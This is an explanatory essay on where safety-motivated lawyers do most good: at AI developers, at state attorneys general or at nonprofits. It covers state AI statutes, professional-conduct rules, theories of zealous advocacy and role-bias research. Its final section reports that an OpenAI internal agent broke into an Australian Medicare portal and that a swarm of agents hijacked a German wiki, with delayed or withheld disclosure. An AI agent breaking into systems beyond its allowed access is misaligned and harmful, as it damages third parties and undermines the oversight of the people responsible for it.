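# Whether safety-motivated lawyers should work for AI developers, regulators or advocates

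## The choice and the three kinds of employer

A safety-motivated lawyer, meaning one who chooses work mainly to reduce serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI), could work for three kinds of employer and has reason to ask where they would do the most good. Companies that train AI models hire lawyers for advice and defence. Governments hire them to write and enforce rules for those companies. Nonprofits and plaintiffs' firms hire them to press companies and governments from outside. The question arises mainly in the United States, where most of the leading companies and court cases are.

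Suppose a litigator ten years into a career has three job offers. The first is from a developer, meaning a company that trains frontier models (the most capable models of their time). The second is from the office of a state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, who can investigate and sue companies and who oversees charities. The third is from a nonprofit with four or five lawyers. The jobs differ in pay, daily work and client, and who the client is largely determines what the lawyer must do, may do and has to keep secret.

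### The law that creates the work

As of December 2026, much of the new work comes from state statutes. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* adds that the state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million and that whistleblowers can sue over retaliation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires reports within 72 hours. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Illinois' SB 315 takes effect at the same time and also requires independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required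 providers of general-purpose models to document them, and providers of the most powerful ones to assess and reduce systemic risks. Older law matters as much. States have brought most of their AI cases under general consumer-protection statutes, and charity law gave the attorneys general of California and Delaware a say in OpenAI's plan to change from a nonprofit to a for-profit company.

The state statutes may not last in their present form. Congress had still passed no comprehensive AI law on 2 December, when Keith (2026) reported on the debate in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. A House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends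 No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a November outline from one of the bill's two sponsors that would instead let stricter state laws stand. The bill itself leaves generally applicable law alone, so a state enforcer could lose some powers under the AI statutes and still bring consumer-protection cases. A lawyer hired to help a developer comply with three state laws might end up working on one federal law instead.

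### At the developer

An in-house litigator spends much of the week managing other lawyers. The lawyer in OpenAI's *Counsel, Litigation* posting oversees outside counsel through discovery, motions, trial preparation and settlement talks, assesses risk with colleagues in other departments, and keeps company leaders informed. The matters are commercial disputes, copyright and trademark suits, and regulatory investigations, and only the investigations are likely to depend on whether a model is safe. OpenAI wants at least eight years' experience and an active law licence, and pays $248,000 to $275,000 plus equity.

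Other lawyers at a developer work much more directly on that question. Anthropic's *Regulatory Counsel, AI Regulation, US* "owns" the company's published safety frameworks and its incident-reporting duties, both of which SB 53 and the RAISE Act require. The post pays $335,000 to $385,000. A lawyer in Anthropic's *Research Counsel* role reviews system cards, the documents in which a developer describes a model's abilities and risks, and supports the company's policy on biological and chemical dangers. Anthropic's *Product Counsel, Safety* is the first legal contact when an AI system's behavior calls for a lawyer. A safety-motivated litigator would do well to consider which of these roles is available before comparing companies.

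The jobs closest to a developer's decisions may also be the hardest for a litigator to get. Anthropic wants its regulatory counsel to have dealt with regulators in a "non-contentious supervisory capacity", and prefers eight to twelve years of regulatory work. A litigator's experience is better suited to Anthropic's *Regulatory Investigations Counsel* job, which involves managing government inquiries into the company from first contact to resolution. In that job, the litigator would be responding to the same attorney general's office that made the rival offer.

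Job postings are advertisements, and the actual work will be messier than they suggest. Lawyers' own accounts help a little. Aparna Sridhar, a litigator at Anthropic, told Mehta (2026), in *Redefining the In-House Role in the AI Era*, that good lawyers there ask whether a step is right for the company's mission even if a conventional company would not take it. When asked, she said the mission changes how she approaches litigation risk and regulators. But she was describing her own employer's culture in an interview for business readers, and her account cannot establish how often Anthropic follows its mission when doing so costs money.

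The client in all these jobs is the company itself. Under Rule 1.13 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, a code of lawyers' duties that the states adopt with changes, a lawyer for an organisation represents the organisation acting through the people authorised to speak for it. The chief executive gives the lawyer instructions but is not the client, and neither are the company's safety researchers, the users of its product or the public.

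### At the attorney general's office

New York has the clearest example of the second kind of employer, the regulator. On 17 November 2026 its attorney general, Letitia James, announced an AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency Unit and began recruiting attorneys for it. Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) calls it apparently the first state enforcement team to work only on AI. The unit will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and the state's other AI laws, develop policy proposals, and provide technical expertise to the rest of the attorney general's office. The legislature gave the power to write rules under the RAISE Act to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which is a better fit for a lawyer who would rather draft regulations than bring cases.

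Work on a case starts long before any lawsuit. According to an analysis on Mondaq, state attorneys general can issue civil investigative demands (orders to produce documents or answers during an investigation), subpoena records and compel testimony, and they often pool investigations with other states. So the litigator's week might include drafting a demand, reading what the company sends back, arguing with its counsel about what is missing, and calling colleagues in other states. Companies do not always comply. In October 2026 Arizona's attorney general asked a court to make the gaming company Roblox hand over documents about children's safety on its platform.

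A lawyer in a state attorney general's office may spend little of the week on AI. Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026) lists that Roblox petition among the actions of a single week, 15 to 21 October. In the same week, 40 attorneys general filed a notice in the bankruptcy of Character Technologies, whose chatbot platform had drawn a wrongful-death suit over a child. Another 18 of them announced a $664 million settlement with a lease-to-own finance company, and California settled with the former 23andMe over a data breach. Only the bankruptcy involved an AI company. A specialist unit will see more AI than that, but the New York unit's stated priorities also include digital scams, data privacy and cybersecurity, and a new hire could spend months on those without working on a case about a frontier model.

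The client here is the government, though lawyers disagree about which part of it. Under the official comment to Rule 1.13, the client may be a particular agency, a branch of government or the government as a whole. In practice the attorney general, an elected politician in most states, decides which cases to bring and when to settle. If a chatbot has harmed a child, the child's parent may be the state's best witness but is not the client of the state's lawyer.

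### At the nonprofit

An advocate, meaning a lawyer at a nonprofit or plaintiffs' firm who presses companies or governments from outside, has the least predictable week of the three. The career of Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), gives some idea of the range. He ran EPIC's litigation and its amicus programme (amicus briefs are arguments submitted to a court by someone outside the case), and the Supreme Court cited one of his briefs when it protected mobile phones from warrantless searches. In EPIC's fight over federal power to override state AI laws, the steps traced by Broadband Breakfast all took place outside court: a statement the day after the president's executive order of December 2025, an op-ed that week, a same-day response to a White House framework in March, and formal comments to the Federal Trade Commission in July.

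At a smaller group, the same person may also handle the organisation's own legal compliance. *AI safety advocacy*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a combined post of general counsel and policy adviser who handles the nonprofit's compliance and drafts bill text. Its main example of legal advocacy is the OpenAI restructuring. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, helped organise a coalition letter on the safeguards that the change would remove, and the advocacy group Encode AI filed an amicus brief. Both also briefed the two attorneys general, who later imposed conditions on the company.

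Going through a public official is often an advocate's only option. The RAISE Act gives private parties no right to sue over violations, so a nonprofit that believes a developer has broken it must persuade the attorney general to act or find someone with a claim under another law. The nonprofit's lawyers will also know less than those working for the developer or the regulator. SB 53 exempts reports of critical safety incidents from California's public-records law, according to the legislative digest reproduced by CalMatters, so the company's and the state's lawyers may read a report that the advocate cannot get through a records request.

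The advocate's client is a named person or organisation. When a nonprofit files a brief in its own name, its staff lawyer represents the nonprofit. When the lawyer sues on behalf of a bereaved parent or a dismissed engineer, that person is the client and decides whether to settle, even if a trial would do more for the cause.

### Legal jobs and policy jobs

All three offers are for practising law. Many people with law degrees at these employers instead lobby, write policy papers or run compliance programmes. Job titles don't reliably show the difference. OpenAI's *Counsel, AI Policy* posting places the job in the legal department, with the same pay range as the litigation job, but lists no law licence among the qualifications. The work is to analyse proposed laws, help form the company's positions on them and advise its Global Affairs team. Jobs also often combine legal practice with policy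 work. Anthropic keeps a Policy team separate from its lawyers but expects its regulatory counsel to help with comment letters on proposed rules. The New York unit's attorneys will develop policy proposals too, and the nonprofit's general counsel drafts bills.

A lawyer's strictest duties come from representing a client. A lawyer who gives legal advice must keep information relating to the representation confidential, even after the job ends. The lawyer must also avoid conflicts between clients, including past ones, and pursue the client's lawful aims with commitment, whatever the lawyer privately thinks of them. A lobbyist with a law degree has the duties set by the employment contract and general law. Those duties can still be extensive, but they are different and have different exceptions, and the lobbyist can usually join the other side without asking a former client's permission. Attorney-client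 privilege, which keeps confidential legal advice out of court, does not cover business or political advice merely because a lawyer gave it. Some professional rules, including the ban on dishonest conduct, apply to licensed lawyers in any job.

A policy job at a developer might give the litigator more influence over what the company says to legislators and more freedom to leave and speak afterwards. But the litigator would give up the standing of the person who tells the company what the law forbids.

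### What "most good" means

The job that does the most good is the one that most reduces serious harm from AI, with each harm weighted by its severity and likelihood. People define serious harm differently. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* gives that statute's threshold for catastrophic risk as a model materially contributing, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than fifty people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. A lawyer who cares chiefly about events on that scale may rank the three offers differently from one who cares chiefly about chatbots harming teenagers. The developer's regulatory counsel works mostly on catastrophic risk, while state attorneys general have so far sued mostly over harm to teenagers from chatbots.

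Part of the answer depends on what the employer can achieve. A developer can decline to release a model. An attorney general can ask a court to order changes or impose a penalty. A nonprofit can go to court if it has a client with a claim, but otherwise it has to persuade someone else to act. 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape* describes this as the difference between formal powers, such as the authority to regulate or sue, and informal ones, such as argument and agenda-setting, and says that informal powers can matter as much or more.

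The rest depends on what one more lawyer adds. If the litigator turns the developer down, another experienced litigator will probably take the post and do much the same work. If the nonprofit's second choice is far weaker, or the post would stay empty, the litigator would make more difference there. 80,000 Hours reports that advocacy groups sometimes struggle to find great candidates, though it also says that such jobs are few and that advocates can rarely tell whether they caused a success. The most powerful employer can therefore be the one where an extra lawyer matters least. An extra lawyer can also do harm. A gifted litigator at a developer may defeat a lawsuit that would have made the product safer, and a careless advocate may lose a case that a better one would have won.

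Almost nobody has written about this exact choice. The two 80,000 Hours guides are for people choosing among policy and advocacy careers in general. One suggests that people who expect the important decisions within three to five years might prefer a short master's degree to a long law degree, but that doesn't help a litigator who already has a law degree and ten years of trial experience. Writing for lawyers tends to list useful tasks, such as drafting standards or educating legislators, but doesn't cover which employer would make best use of the lawyer doing them. The litigator has to reason from the rules of professional conduct, the handful of AI cases so far, and research on company lawyers, regulators and campaigning lawyers in older industries.

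## Loyalty, zeal and the lawyer's own convictions

Any of the three employers may ask the litigator to argue for something the litigator thinks is wrong. The developer may want to defeat a safety bill. The attorney general may settle a case the litigator would take to trial, and the nonprofit may reject a compromise the litigator would accept. The rules of professional conduct limit what a lawyer can do in that position. Philosophers and law professors have debated since the 1970s whether following those rules is enough.

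### What zeal requires

Lawyers call the committed pursuit of a client's lawful aims "zealous advocacy". Many describe it as their first duty, yet no Model Rule imposes it under that name. The American Bar Association (ABA) called for "warm zeal" in its 1908 canons, according to Stevens in *Defining ‘zealous representation’*. In Canon 7 of its 1969 code, the ABA asked lawyers to represent clients zealously within the bounds of the law. The reason, given in a paragraph under that canon (University of Houston Law Center, *EC 7-1*), was that in a government of laws everyone may seek "any lawful objective through legally permissible means".

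Montgomery McCracken's *Is it Time to Remove “Zeal” From the ABA Model Rules* stresses that both 1969 passages were aspirational, so a lawyer could not be disciplined for falling short of them. This emphasis makes the old duty sound weaker than it was, because a binding rule in the same code forbade lawyers from intentionally failing to seek a client's lawful objectives.

The ABA replaced the code with the Model Rules in 1983. The word "zeal" moved into a new preamble and a comment on Rule 1.3, according to Washington State Bar News' *Whatever Happened to Zeal?* (2025). The rule itself requires only "reasonable diligence and promptness". Nebraska Judicial Branch's *§ 3-501.3. Diligence* reproduces a version of the comment that calls for "zeal in advocacy" but adds that a lawyer need not press every advantage.

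States have since diverged on whether their rules should mention zeal. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Rules of Professional Conduct Rule 1.3* keeps the old phrase in the rule itself. Ohio removed it even from the comment because, according to the drafters' notes to *Ohio R. Prof'l. Cond. 1.3*, lawyers often use zealous advocacy as an excuse for bad behaviour. Under either version, a lawyer who quietly does a poor job because they find the client's aim distasteful still breaks the rule on diligence.

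A lawyer can be zealous without exaggerating. In a Washington criminal case that the state's bar magazine describes, a lawyer presented the client's alibi testimony without embellishing it, and the appeals court found no lack of zeal.

vLex's *Scope of Representation and Allocation of Authority Between Client and Lawyer* sets out Rule 1.2(a), which requires a lawyer to follow the client's decisions about objectives, including whether to settle, and to consult the client about means. Under Rule 1.2(b), representing a client is not an endorsement of the client's political, economic, social or moral views. A developer's lawyer can therefore sign a brief against a safety law without claiming to oppose the law personally. But a professional code can't settle by declaration whether the lawyer shares moral responsibility for the result.

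### Where it stops

The ABA's version of Rule 1.2(d) bars a lawyer from assisting conduct that the lawyer "knows is criminal or fraudulent". Much of what a safety-motivated lawyer fears would be neither. For example, a developer might release a model after one week of safety tests when its own researchers wanted three months. If no law or published commitment requires the longer period, the company's lawyer may help with the release.

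Other rules limit how a lawyer argues. A lawyer may not bring frivolous claims, hide binding precedent from a court, or knowingly make a false statement of material fact or law to anyone while representing a client. For example, a lawyer who believes a model is dangerous may not tell a regulator that the company's tests found no problems when the lawyer knows that they found some.

Rule 2.1 gives lawyers the most freedom to express their convictions. It requires independent judgment and candid advice, and allows that advice to cover moral, economic, social and political considerations as well as law. A company lawyer can tell the chief executive that a plan is legal but reckless. The company may ignore the warning. Later sections cover the rules on what the lawyer may then do inside the company or reveal outside it.

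Strong convictions can also create a conflict of interest. Under Rule 1.7(a)(2), a conflict exists when there is a significant risk that a lawyer's personal interests will materially limit the representation. The State Bar of Arizona's *ER 1.2 Scope of Representation* applies this rule to politics, so a lawyer whose political views might weaken the work should check for a conflict. Disagreement with a client creates a conflict only if it would lead the lawyer to hold back. A lawyer who has a conflict can continue only if they reasonably believe they can still do the job properly and the client gives informed consent, confirmed in writing.

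A lawyer may also withdraw for any reason under Rule 1.16(b) if doing so would not materially harm the client. Even if it would, the lawyer may withdraw when the client insists on action the lawyer finds repugnant or fundamentally disagrees with. In a pending case, the lawyer usually needs the court's permission. An outside lawyer who withdraws loses a client, while an in-house lawyer who cannot pass the task to a colleague may have to resign.

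### The argument for a lawyer's moral licence

The rules permit a lawyer to serve lawful aims that the lawyer thinks are bad. *The Lawyer as Friend* (1976), by Charles Fried, argues that a good person can do so. Its first premise is that people may put the interests of particular people, such as friends and family, first even when strangers have greater needs. The second is that a lawyer is a friend for a limited purpose, who takes on the client's interests within the legal system. If both hold, the lawyer may favour the client over the public. Fried still thinks that a lawyer who lies or humiliates a witness does a personal wrong, but he blames the legal system when a lawyer uses an unfair rule on a client's behalf.

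The friendship comparison is the argument's weak point. Friends usually care about each other before one asks for help, and paying someone by the hour doesn't create a friendship. The comparison fits a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars even less well, since a company has no feelings and no life of its own.

Stephen Pepper's *The Lawyer's Amoral Ethical Role* (1986) makes the case without friendship. It runs roughly as follows:

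1. When a society leaves conduct lawful, it leaves the decision about that conduct to individuals.
2. Making such decisions for oneself has moral value.
3. Modern law is so complicated that most people need a lawyer to use it.
4. A lawyer who refuses lawful help on moral grounds therefore takes the decision away from the client, and if most lawyers did so, the profession would rule over everyone else.

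Pepper concluded that giving people access to the law is good work even when they use it badly. He wanted lawyers to raise moral objections with their clients, and he left room for conscientious refusal in extreme cases. He also saw a problem with his argument. It treats the law as a fixed boundary, but lawyers often have to argue about where it is, and a clever one can move it. This problem is serious in AI, where courts have interpreted few of the new statutes.

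### The case against it

Richard Wasserstrom had already described the danger in *Lawyers as Professionals* (1975), written with the lawyers of Watergate in mind. A role can give someone good reason to ignore considerations that would otherwise matter, as when parents favour their own child. Wasserstrom thought criminal defence might be such a role, but doubted that the same reasons applied to the rest of lawyers' work. Outside criminal defence, he argued, lawyers live in a simplified moral world in which they need not ask whether a client's aim is worth pursuing. He also worried that the habits of the job would carry over into the rest of a lawyer's life.

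David Luban disputed Pepper's second premise. He argued that it can be good that people decide for themselves whether to do something and still bad that they do it, so the value of the choice doesn't automatically justify helping with the act. He also denied that a lawyer who refuses to help is acting as a ruler, because people routinely refuse to help each other with lawful but nasty plans, and social life depends on their doing so.

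In *Lawyers and Justice* (1988), Luban also challenged lawyers' most common defence, that partisan argument on both sides helps courts reach the truth. The old ABA code relied on this defence. A passage in University of Houston Law Center's *Duty of the Lawyer to a Client* explains that hearing an advocate counters the tendency to judge too quickly, and concludes that a lawyer's duties to client and legal system are the same. Luban replied that nobody had shown adversarial trials to be better at finding the truth than the alternatives. He argued that they may work about as well and that replacing them would be disruptive. He thought this justified keeping the system but was too weak to excuse a lawyer who seriously harms an innocent third party. He made an exception for criminal defence, where one person faces the power of the state.

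The preamble to the Model Rules, as quoted in *The Myth and the Mischief of Zealous Advocacy*, allows a zealous advocate to "assume that justice is being done" when the opposing party is "well represented", which is a narrower claim than many lawyers make. People whom a future AI system might injure have no lawyer representing them when a developer negotiates with a regulator.

In *The Practice of Justice* (1998), William Simon argues instead that lawyers should do what seems most likely to promote justice in the particular case. He uses "justice" to mean legal merit, including the purposes behind a statute, and not the lawyer's personal morality. In his view, a lawyer can leave more of the decision to a judge who will see all the relevant evidence, but has more responsibility when the other side is ignorant or has no lawyer. Critics answer that clients couldn't predict what their own lawyers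 would be willing to do, and that lawyers disagree about merit almost as much as about morals.

W. Bradley Wendel used that disagreement to defend a different version of the lawyer's role in *Lawyers and Fidelity to Law* (2010). People with incompatible moral views have to live together, he argues, and law lets them settle what to do through procedures that treat them as equals. That settlement deserves respect even from people who would have decided differently. Lawyers undermine it if they substitute their private morality for it or twist the law to get a client something the law does not allow. In his view, lawyers should therefore protect a client's legal entitlements, which may be much less than the client wants.

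This seems the best defence of ordinary legal work at a developer, since it explains both why the lawyer should serve the company and why they should sometimes refuse to. But it depends on the law having settled which risks are acceptable. Where legislators have not yet considered a risk, the fact that conduct is legal shows very little about what citizens have agreed to accept.

### Whether choosing a client needs a defence

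Even if lawyers must serve every client zealously, they usually choose their clients. American lawyers can turn down almost any private client, and Fried's own comparison of lawyers to friends suggests a similar freedom, because people choose their friends.

Monroe Freedman, one of the strongest defenders of zealous advocacy, argued in a 1993 *Legal Times* column, *Must You Be the Devil's Advocate?*, that others may fairly ask a lawyer to justify taking a case he was free to decline. He was writing about Michael Tigar, who was representing John Demjanjuk, a retired Ohio car worker accused of having been a guard at the Treblinka death camp. Freedman accepted that once Tigar took the case, he owed Demjanjuk everything the law allowed. Tigar objected that demands for justification would scare lawyers away from hated clients. He also gave his reasons for taking the case, chiefly that government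 lawyers had withheld evidence that pointed to another man. Later that year a federal appeals court found that the government's conduct amounted to fraud on the court.

Tigar's worry is serious when a client may be left without a lawyer, but it has much less force for a rich company with a choice of law firms. Activists have used a similar argument against lawyers for fossil-fuel companies. In January 2020 Harvard law students disrupted a recruiting event held by Paul, Weiss, a firm that defended ExxonMobil, and that autumn a student group began grading large firms on their litigation, deals and lobbying for the industry. The firms' defenders replied that oil companies are lawful businesses with the same right to counsel as anyone else. The students could accept that right and still argue that no particular graduate had to represent the companies.

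In England and Wales, however, the "cab-rank rule" normally requires self-employed barristers to take a case in their field if they are available and the fee is proper. In March 2023 more than 120 lawyers, mostly English, announced that they would not act for new fossil-fuel projects or prosecute peaceful climate protesters. The barristers among them were promising to break this rule, and the Bar Council criticised them for it. Where the rule applies, critics have little ground to blame a barrister for a client. It doesn't apply to taking a salaried job at a developer, which is a free choice.

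An in-house lawyer makes that choice once and then has less say over which matters to take than a partner at a law firm, who can accept a developer's regulatory work and refuse its lobbying. Before joining the company, the litigator should therefore look at which bills and lawsuits it has fought, and ask in the interview who would have to work on the next one.

### A brief against a safety bill

Suppose the litigator takes the developer's offer. A state legislator then introduces a bill that would require independent safety audits before a company releases a frontier model. The litigator agrees with the bill. The general counsel, who heads the developer's legal staff, asks the litigator to write a brief for the legislature arguing that the audits would be unconstitutional and wouldn't make anyone safer.

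The rules allow the litigator to write the brief. They also allow the litigator to argue first, including on moral grounds, that the company should support the bill or ask for amendments. If the company still wants the brief, the litigator has to decide honestly whether they can write it well. If they can't, they should tell the general counsel and ask for a colleague to take it on. Agreeing and then leaving out the best arguments would deceive the client, which is far worse professionally than refusing.

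Fried would probably see little wrong with the assignment. Pepper's argument fits it less well, because the lawyer he describes gives clients access to existing law, while this company wants to stop a bill from becoming law. The company has a constitutional right to petition the legislature, but it can do that through a lobbyist. A reader of Wasserstrom would ask what the litigator would do outside the professional role. Someone who believes that a bill could prevent many deaths would not normally take a salary to write against it.

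Luban's objection is stronger here than it would be in court. A legislative committee has no judge, no rules of evidence and no guarantee that anyone competent will answer the company's brief. For Simon, much depends on whether the constitutional argument has merit. Wendel's theory would let the litigator help, since the public has not yet settled the issue and companies may take part in settling it. But the litigator would have to describe constitutional law fairly, with no judge there to correct a stretched reading.

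The litigator may think the bill is good policy and still believe that it has the constitutional problems the brief describes, and a legislature benefits from hearing about them before it votes. But the litigator believes the brief's other claim, that audits would make nobody safer, is false. The rules forbid supporting that claim with factual statements the litigator knows are untrue. They permit it if it rests on a disputed prediction, but none of the better arguments for a lawyer's moral licence gives much reason to write it. The litigator could reasonably offer to write the constitutional argument and decline to write the one about audits, while expecting that somebody else will.

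If the bill passes and the company sues, the moral case for taking part is stronger, because the state will have its own lawyers, each side can expose the other's mistakes, and a judge will decide.

### When the government opposes the bill

Now suppose the litigator works for a government that opposes the same bill. In December 2025 the president directed the Justice Department by executive order to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, so a federal lawyer could face nearly the same request once the bill had passed.

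The duties look much the same on paper. One difference is that "a different balance" between confidentiality and preventing a wrongful act may apply to government lawyers, because public business is involved. This comes from the official comment to Rule 1.13, as quoted in *Ethics Jeopardy*, a set of training slides from the International Municipal Lawyers' Association.

The moral arguments change more. Fried and Pepper defended the freedom of private clients, and a government has no private life to protect. Its lawyers also act with public power behind them. Under the ABA's 1969 code, government lawyers with discretion over litigation, unlike company lawyers, were supposed to avoid bringing or continuing obviously unfair cases. But voters chose the officials who oppose the bill, or chose the people who appointed them, so a staff lawyer who blocks their policy because of a private view about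 AI risk is overriding the voters' choice as well as a boss's. Wendel's argument is therefore stronger in government than at a company, as long as the officials are acting within the law. He insisted just as strongly that government lawyers must not stretch the law to please officials, and used the Justice Department memos that approved torture after 2001 as a leading example.

Government lawyers who object can sometimes step aside. In June 2018 the Justice Department decided to stop defending central parts of the Affordable Care Act, the main federal law on health insurance. Three career lawyers withdrew from the case just before the department filed its brief. They gave no public explanation, and one of them soon resigned.

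### Whether taking a side changes belief

Research on role bias, the tendency to overrate whichever side one represents, gives some reason to think that a safety-motivated lawyer who argues a developer's cases may find it hard to keep an independent private opinion of its safety work. Lawyers' confidence in their own clients is weak evidence of this bias by itself, because people who already agree with a company may be more likely to work for it.

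Eigen and Listokin (2012), in *Do Lawyers Really Believe Their Own Hype, and Should They?*, avoided that problem by studying moot courts, in which law students argue a mock appeal. Over two years they surveyed students at four American law schools who had been assigned to argue for either the petitioner, the side bringing the appeal, or the respondent. After the competitions, the students overwhelmingly thought that the legal merits favoured their assigned side.

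Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, reports that students in the study had put in a median of more than 30 hours and that the assignments were effectively random at three of the four schools. Baratz (2013), in *Attorneys Beware*, reports that students who put in more hours were not more biased. The most confident students also got lower marks for advocacy from their writing instructors. Overconfidence may have made them miss the other side's best points, or weaker students may have been worse at judging a case. If the first explanation is right, the developer's doubting litigator might write a better brief than a true believer.

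Spamann's own experiment shows how quickly the effect can appear. He gave 391 students at two leading law schools the roles of petitioner's lawyer, respondent's lawyer or judge in a mock Supreme Court argument about insider trading. Most had 30 minutes or less to read before a ten-minute argument. Afterwards, the students predicted who would win.

| Assigned role | Share predicting that the petitioner would win |
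|---|---|
| Petitioner's lawyer | 50% |
| Judge | 40% |
| Respondent's lawyer | 20% |

The gap of 30 percentage points between the two sets of lawyers has a margin of error of about 11 points. It was almost the same size in the one semester when students learned their roles five days ahead. Spamann reminded some students just before they made their predictions that they were now giving a neutral opinion. The gap was 26 points with the reminder and 31 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. He points out that a gap of this size could arise even if 70% of the students were not biased at all.

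Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, tested whether taking a side affects judgments of fairness as well as predictions about the outcome. They assigned each of 468 students from twelve law schools to one side of a simulated injury case, then asked what a court would award and what settlement would be fair. The assigned side affected both answers, more so among students who strongly disliked ambiguity. Half the students had to list the weaknesses of their own case, which reduced the bias in their predictions but not in their views of what was fair.

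Experience doesn't seem to fix the problem. UC Irvine's *Lawyers tend to be overconfident about case outcomes, study finds* describes a survey of 481 practising lawyers, who often overestimated their chances in their own cases. Those with more years in practice predicted no better. These lawyers had chosen their work, so the survey can't show how much of the overconfidence comes from taking a side and how much from the kind of person who takes it. Stark and Milyavsky add that the survey's researchers tried to reduce the bias by having lawyers think about weaknesses, but this didn't work in real cases.

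None of these studies shows that a lawyer who joins a developer will stop worrying about AI. The experiments measured opinions soon after a short classroom role, on legal problems most students had no strong views about. Someone who chose a career because of AI risk might hold on to their beliefs much better, or years of salary, friendships and shared information might move them much further than a moot court could. The same pressure would push a litigator at the attorney general's office or the nonprofit towards overrating the case against a company.

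A private resolution to stay neutral is probably too weak a safeguard in any of the three jobs. Before starting work, the litigator could write down what conduct by the employer would be unacceptable, and ask a friend outside the organisation to revisit the list each year, without sharing anything confidential. Nobody has tested whether this works for lawyers, but the list would at least record an opinion formed before the litigator joined a side.

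## How a lawyer inside a developer affects safety

Executives, and rarely lawyers, decide whether a model is safe enough to release, usually after hearing from researchers. A company lawyer can influence that decision by explaining its legal consequences. Suppose a safety researcher reports that a new model may be able to break into other companies' computers, and that the tests for this are only half done. The executives will weigh that worry against the launch date. If the lawyer can show that launching now would break a published commitment, and that the state can penalise the company for breaking it, the executives have another reason to wait and know they have been warned.

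The lawyer's power to stop anything is much narrower. Professional rules let a lawyer refuse to sign a statement they know is false or to help with a crime or fraud. Beyond that, a lawyer can block only what the company's procedures allow, such as a contract or announcement that needs the legal department's approval. The general counsel can overrule a staff lawyer, and the chief executive can overrule the general counsel. Strict rules also limit what a lawyer may tell anyone outside the company.

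### Safety frameworks and release decisions

California's SB 53 gave legal force to documents that developers used to publish voluntarily. The largest developers must now follow the frameworks they publish, justify any material change within 30 days of making it, and avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*.

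A promise that "we will complete cyberattack tests before any release" therefore creates a duty the state can enforce, while "we aim to conduct appropriate testing" creates almost none. A lawyer who thinks only about liability will prefer the vaguer wording. Executives decide how much to promise, but a safety-motivated lawyer can argue for the firmer wording and point out that, under the statute, a framework should explain how the company sets its danger thresholds.

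The lawyer has more control over public claims. If the marketing team wants to announce, falsely, that the model passed all its safety tests, a lawyer with approval rights can hold the announcement until someone corrects it. But the company can delete the claim and still launch the same model, so correcting the claim alone may not make anyone safer.

At the release review, the lawyer compares the company's safety framework with the test record and asks the researchers what is missing. If the framework requires the unfinished tests, the lawyer can tell the executives that launching would be unlawful and refuse to approve a report that says otherwise. If it doesn't, the lawyer can only warn them that a future plaintiff would use the researcher's email to prove that the company knew of the danger. The executives may launch anyway, or they may first amend the framework and publish a justification.

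The penalties give the lawyer only limited leverage to argue for safety. SB 53's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so its maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of what such a company takes in each year. Lawsuits after a serious accident could cost far more, but they are uncertain and may come years later, so a lawyer who exaggerated that risk to win the argument would be misleading the client.

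### Telling outsiders about an incident

After an accident, the lawyer usually works out whom the company must notify and by when. Their advice can speed up or delay the notice. Waiting a week makes the notice more accurate but leaves the affected organisation exposed for another week.

OpenAI waited much longer than that in 2026. It had asked an internal agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) to research medical spending, and in June the agent broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government agency Services Australia runs the portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of government emails and texts, reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. On 10 September the team emailed an inbox meant for tips from the public. That was 84 days after the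 agent first got in, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, and at least 29 days after the company knew. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records. It explained the delay as time spent "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

The Australian government was slow too. The agency's staff saw the email a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach only on 19 September.

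OpenAI's security team sent the email. The public doesn't know what the company's lawyers did in those weeks, including whether any of them reviewed the email, chose the inbox it went to or advised waiting. On the Australian side, the agency's head of cybersecurity consulted its chief legal counsel on 18 September about how to approach OpenAI.

California law would have given little help to a lawyer who wanted to notify the victim sooner. SB 53's 15-day deadline applies to reports to the state, not to victims, and it covers a narrow set of serious incidents that probably excludes a breach in which nobody was hurt. The better argument was that unauthorised access to a computer can be a crime in Australia and that a long silence would look like concealment. A defensive lawyer could use the same criminal risk to argue for delay, because notifying the victim comes close to admitting the act.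 Australia's taskforce has since been considering whether anyone committed an offence.

On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer and former general counsel, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. He said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026).

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not disclose an earlier incident, in which a swarm of its agents hijacked a German wiki, until Reuters revealed it. Unnamed employees said executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had done so, and this denial is the only mention of lawyers in the public record on the incident. The company also said that the industry had no "clear standard" for reporting such behaviour, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki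 incident' and need for more transparency*.

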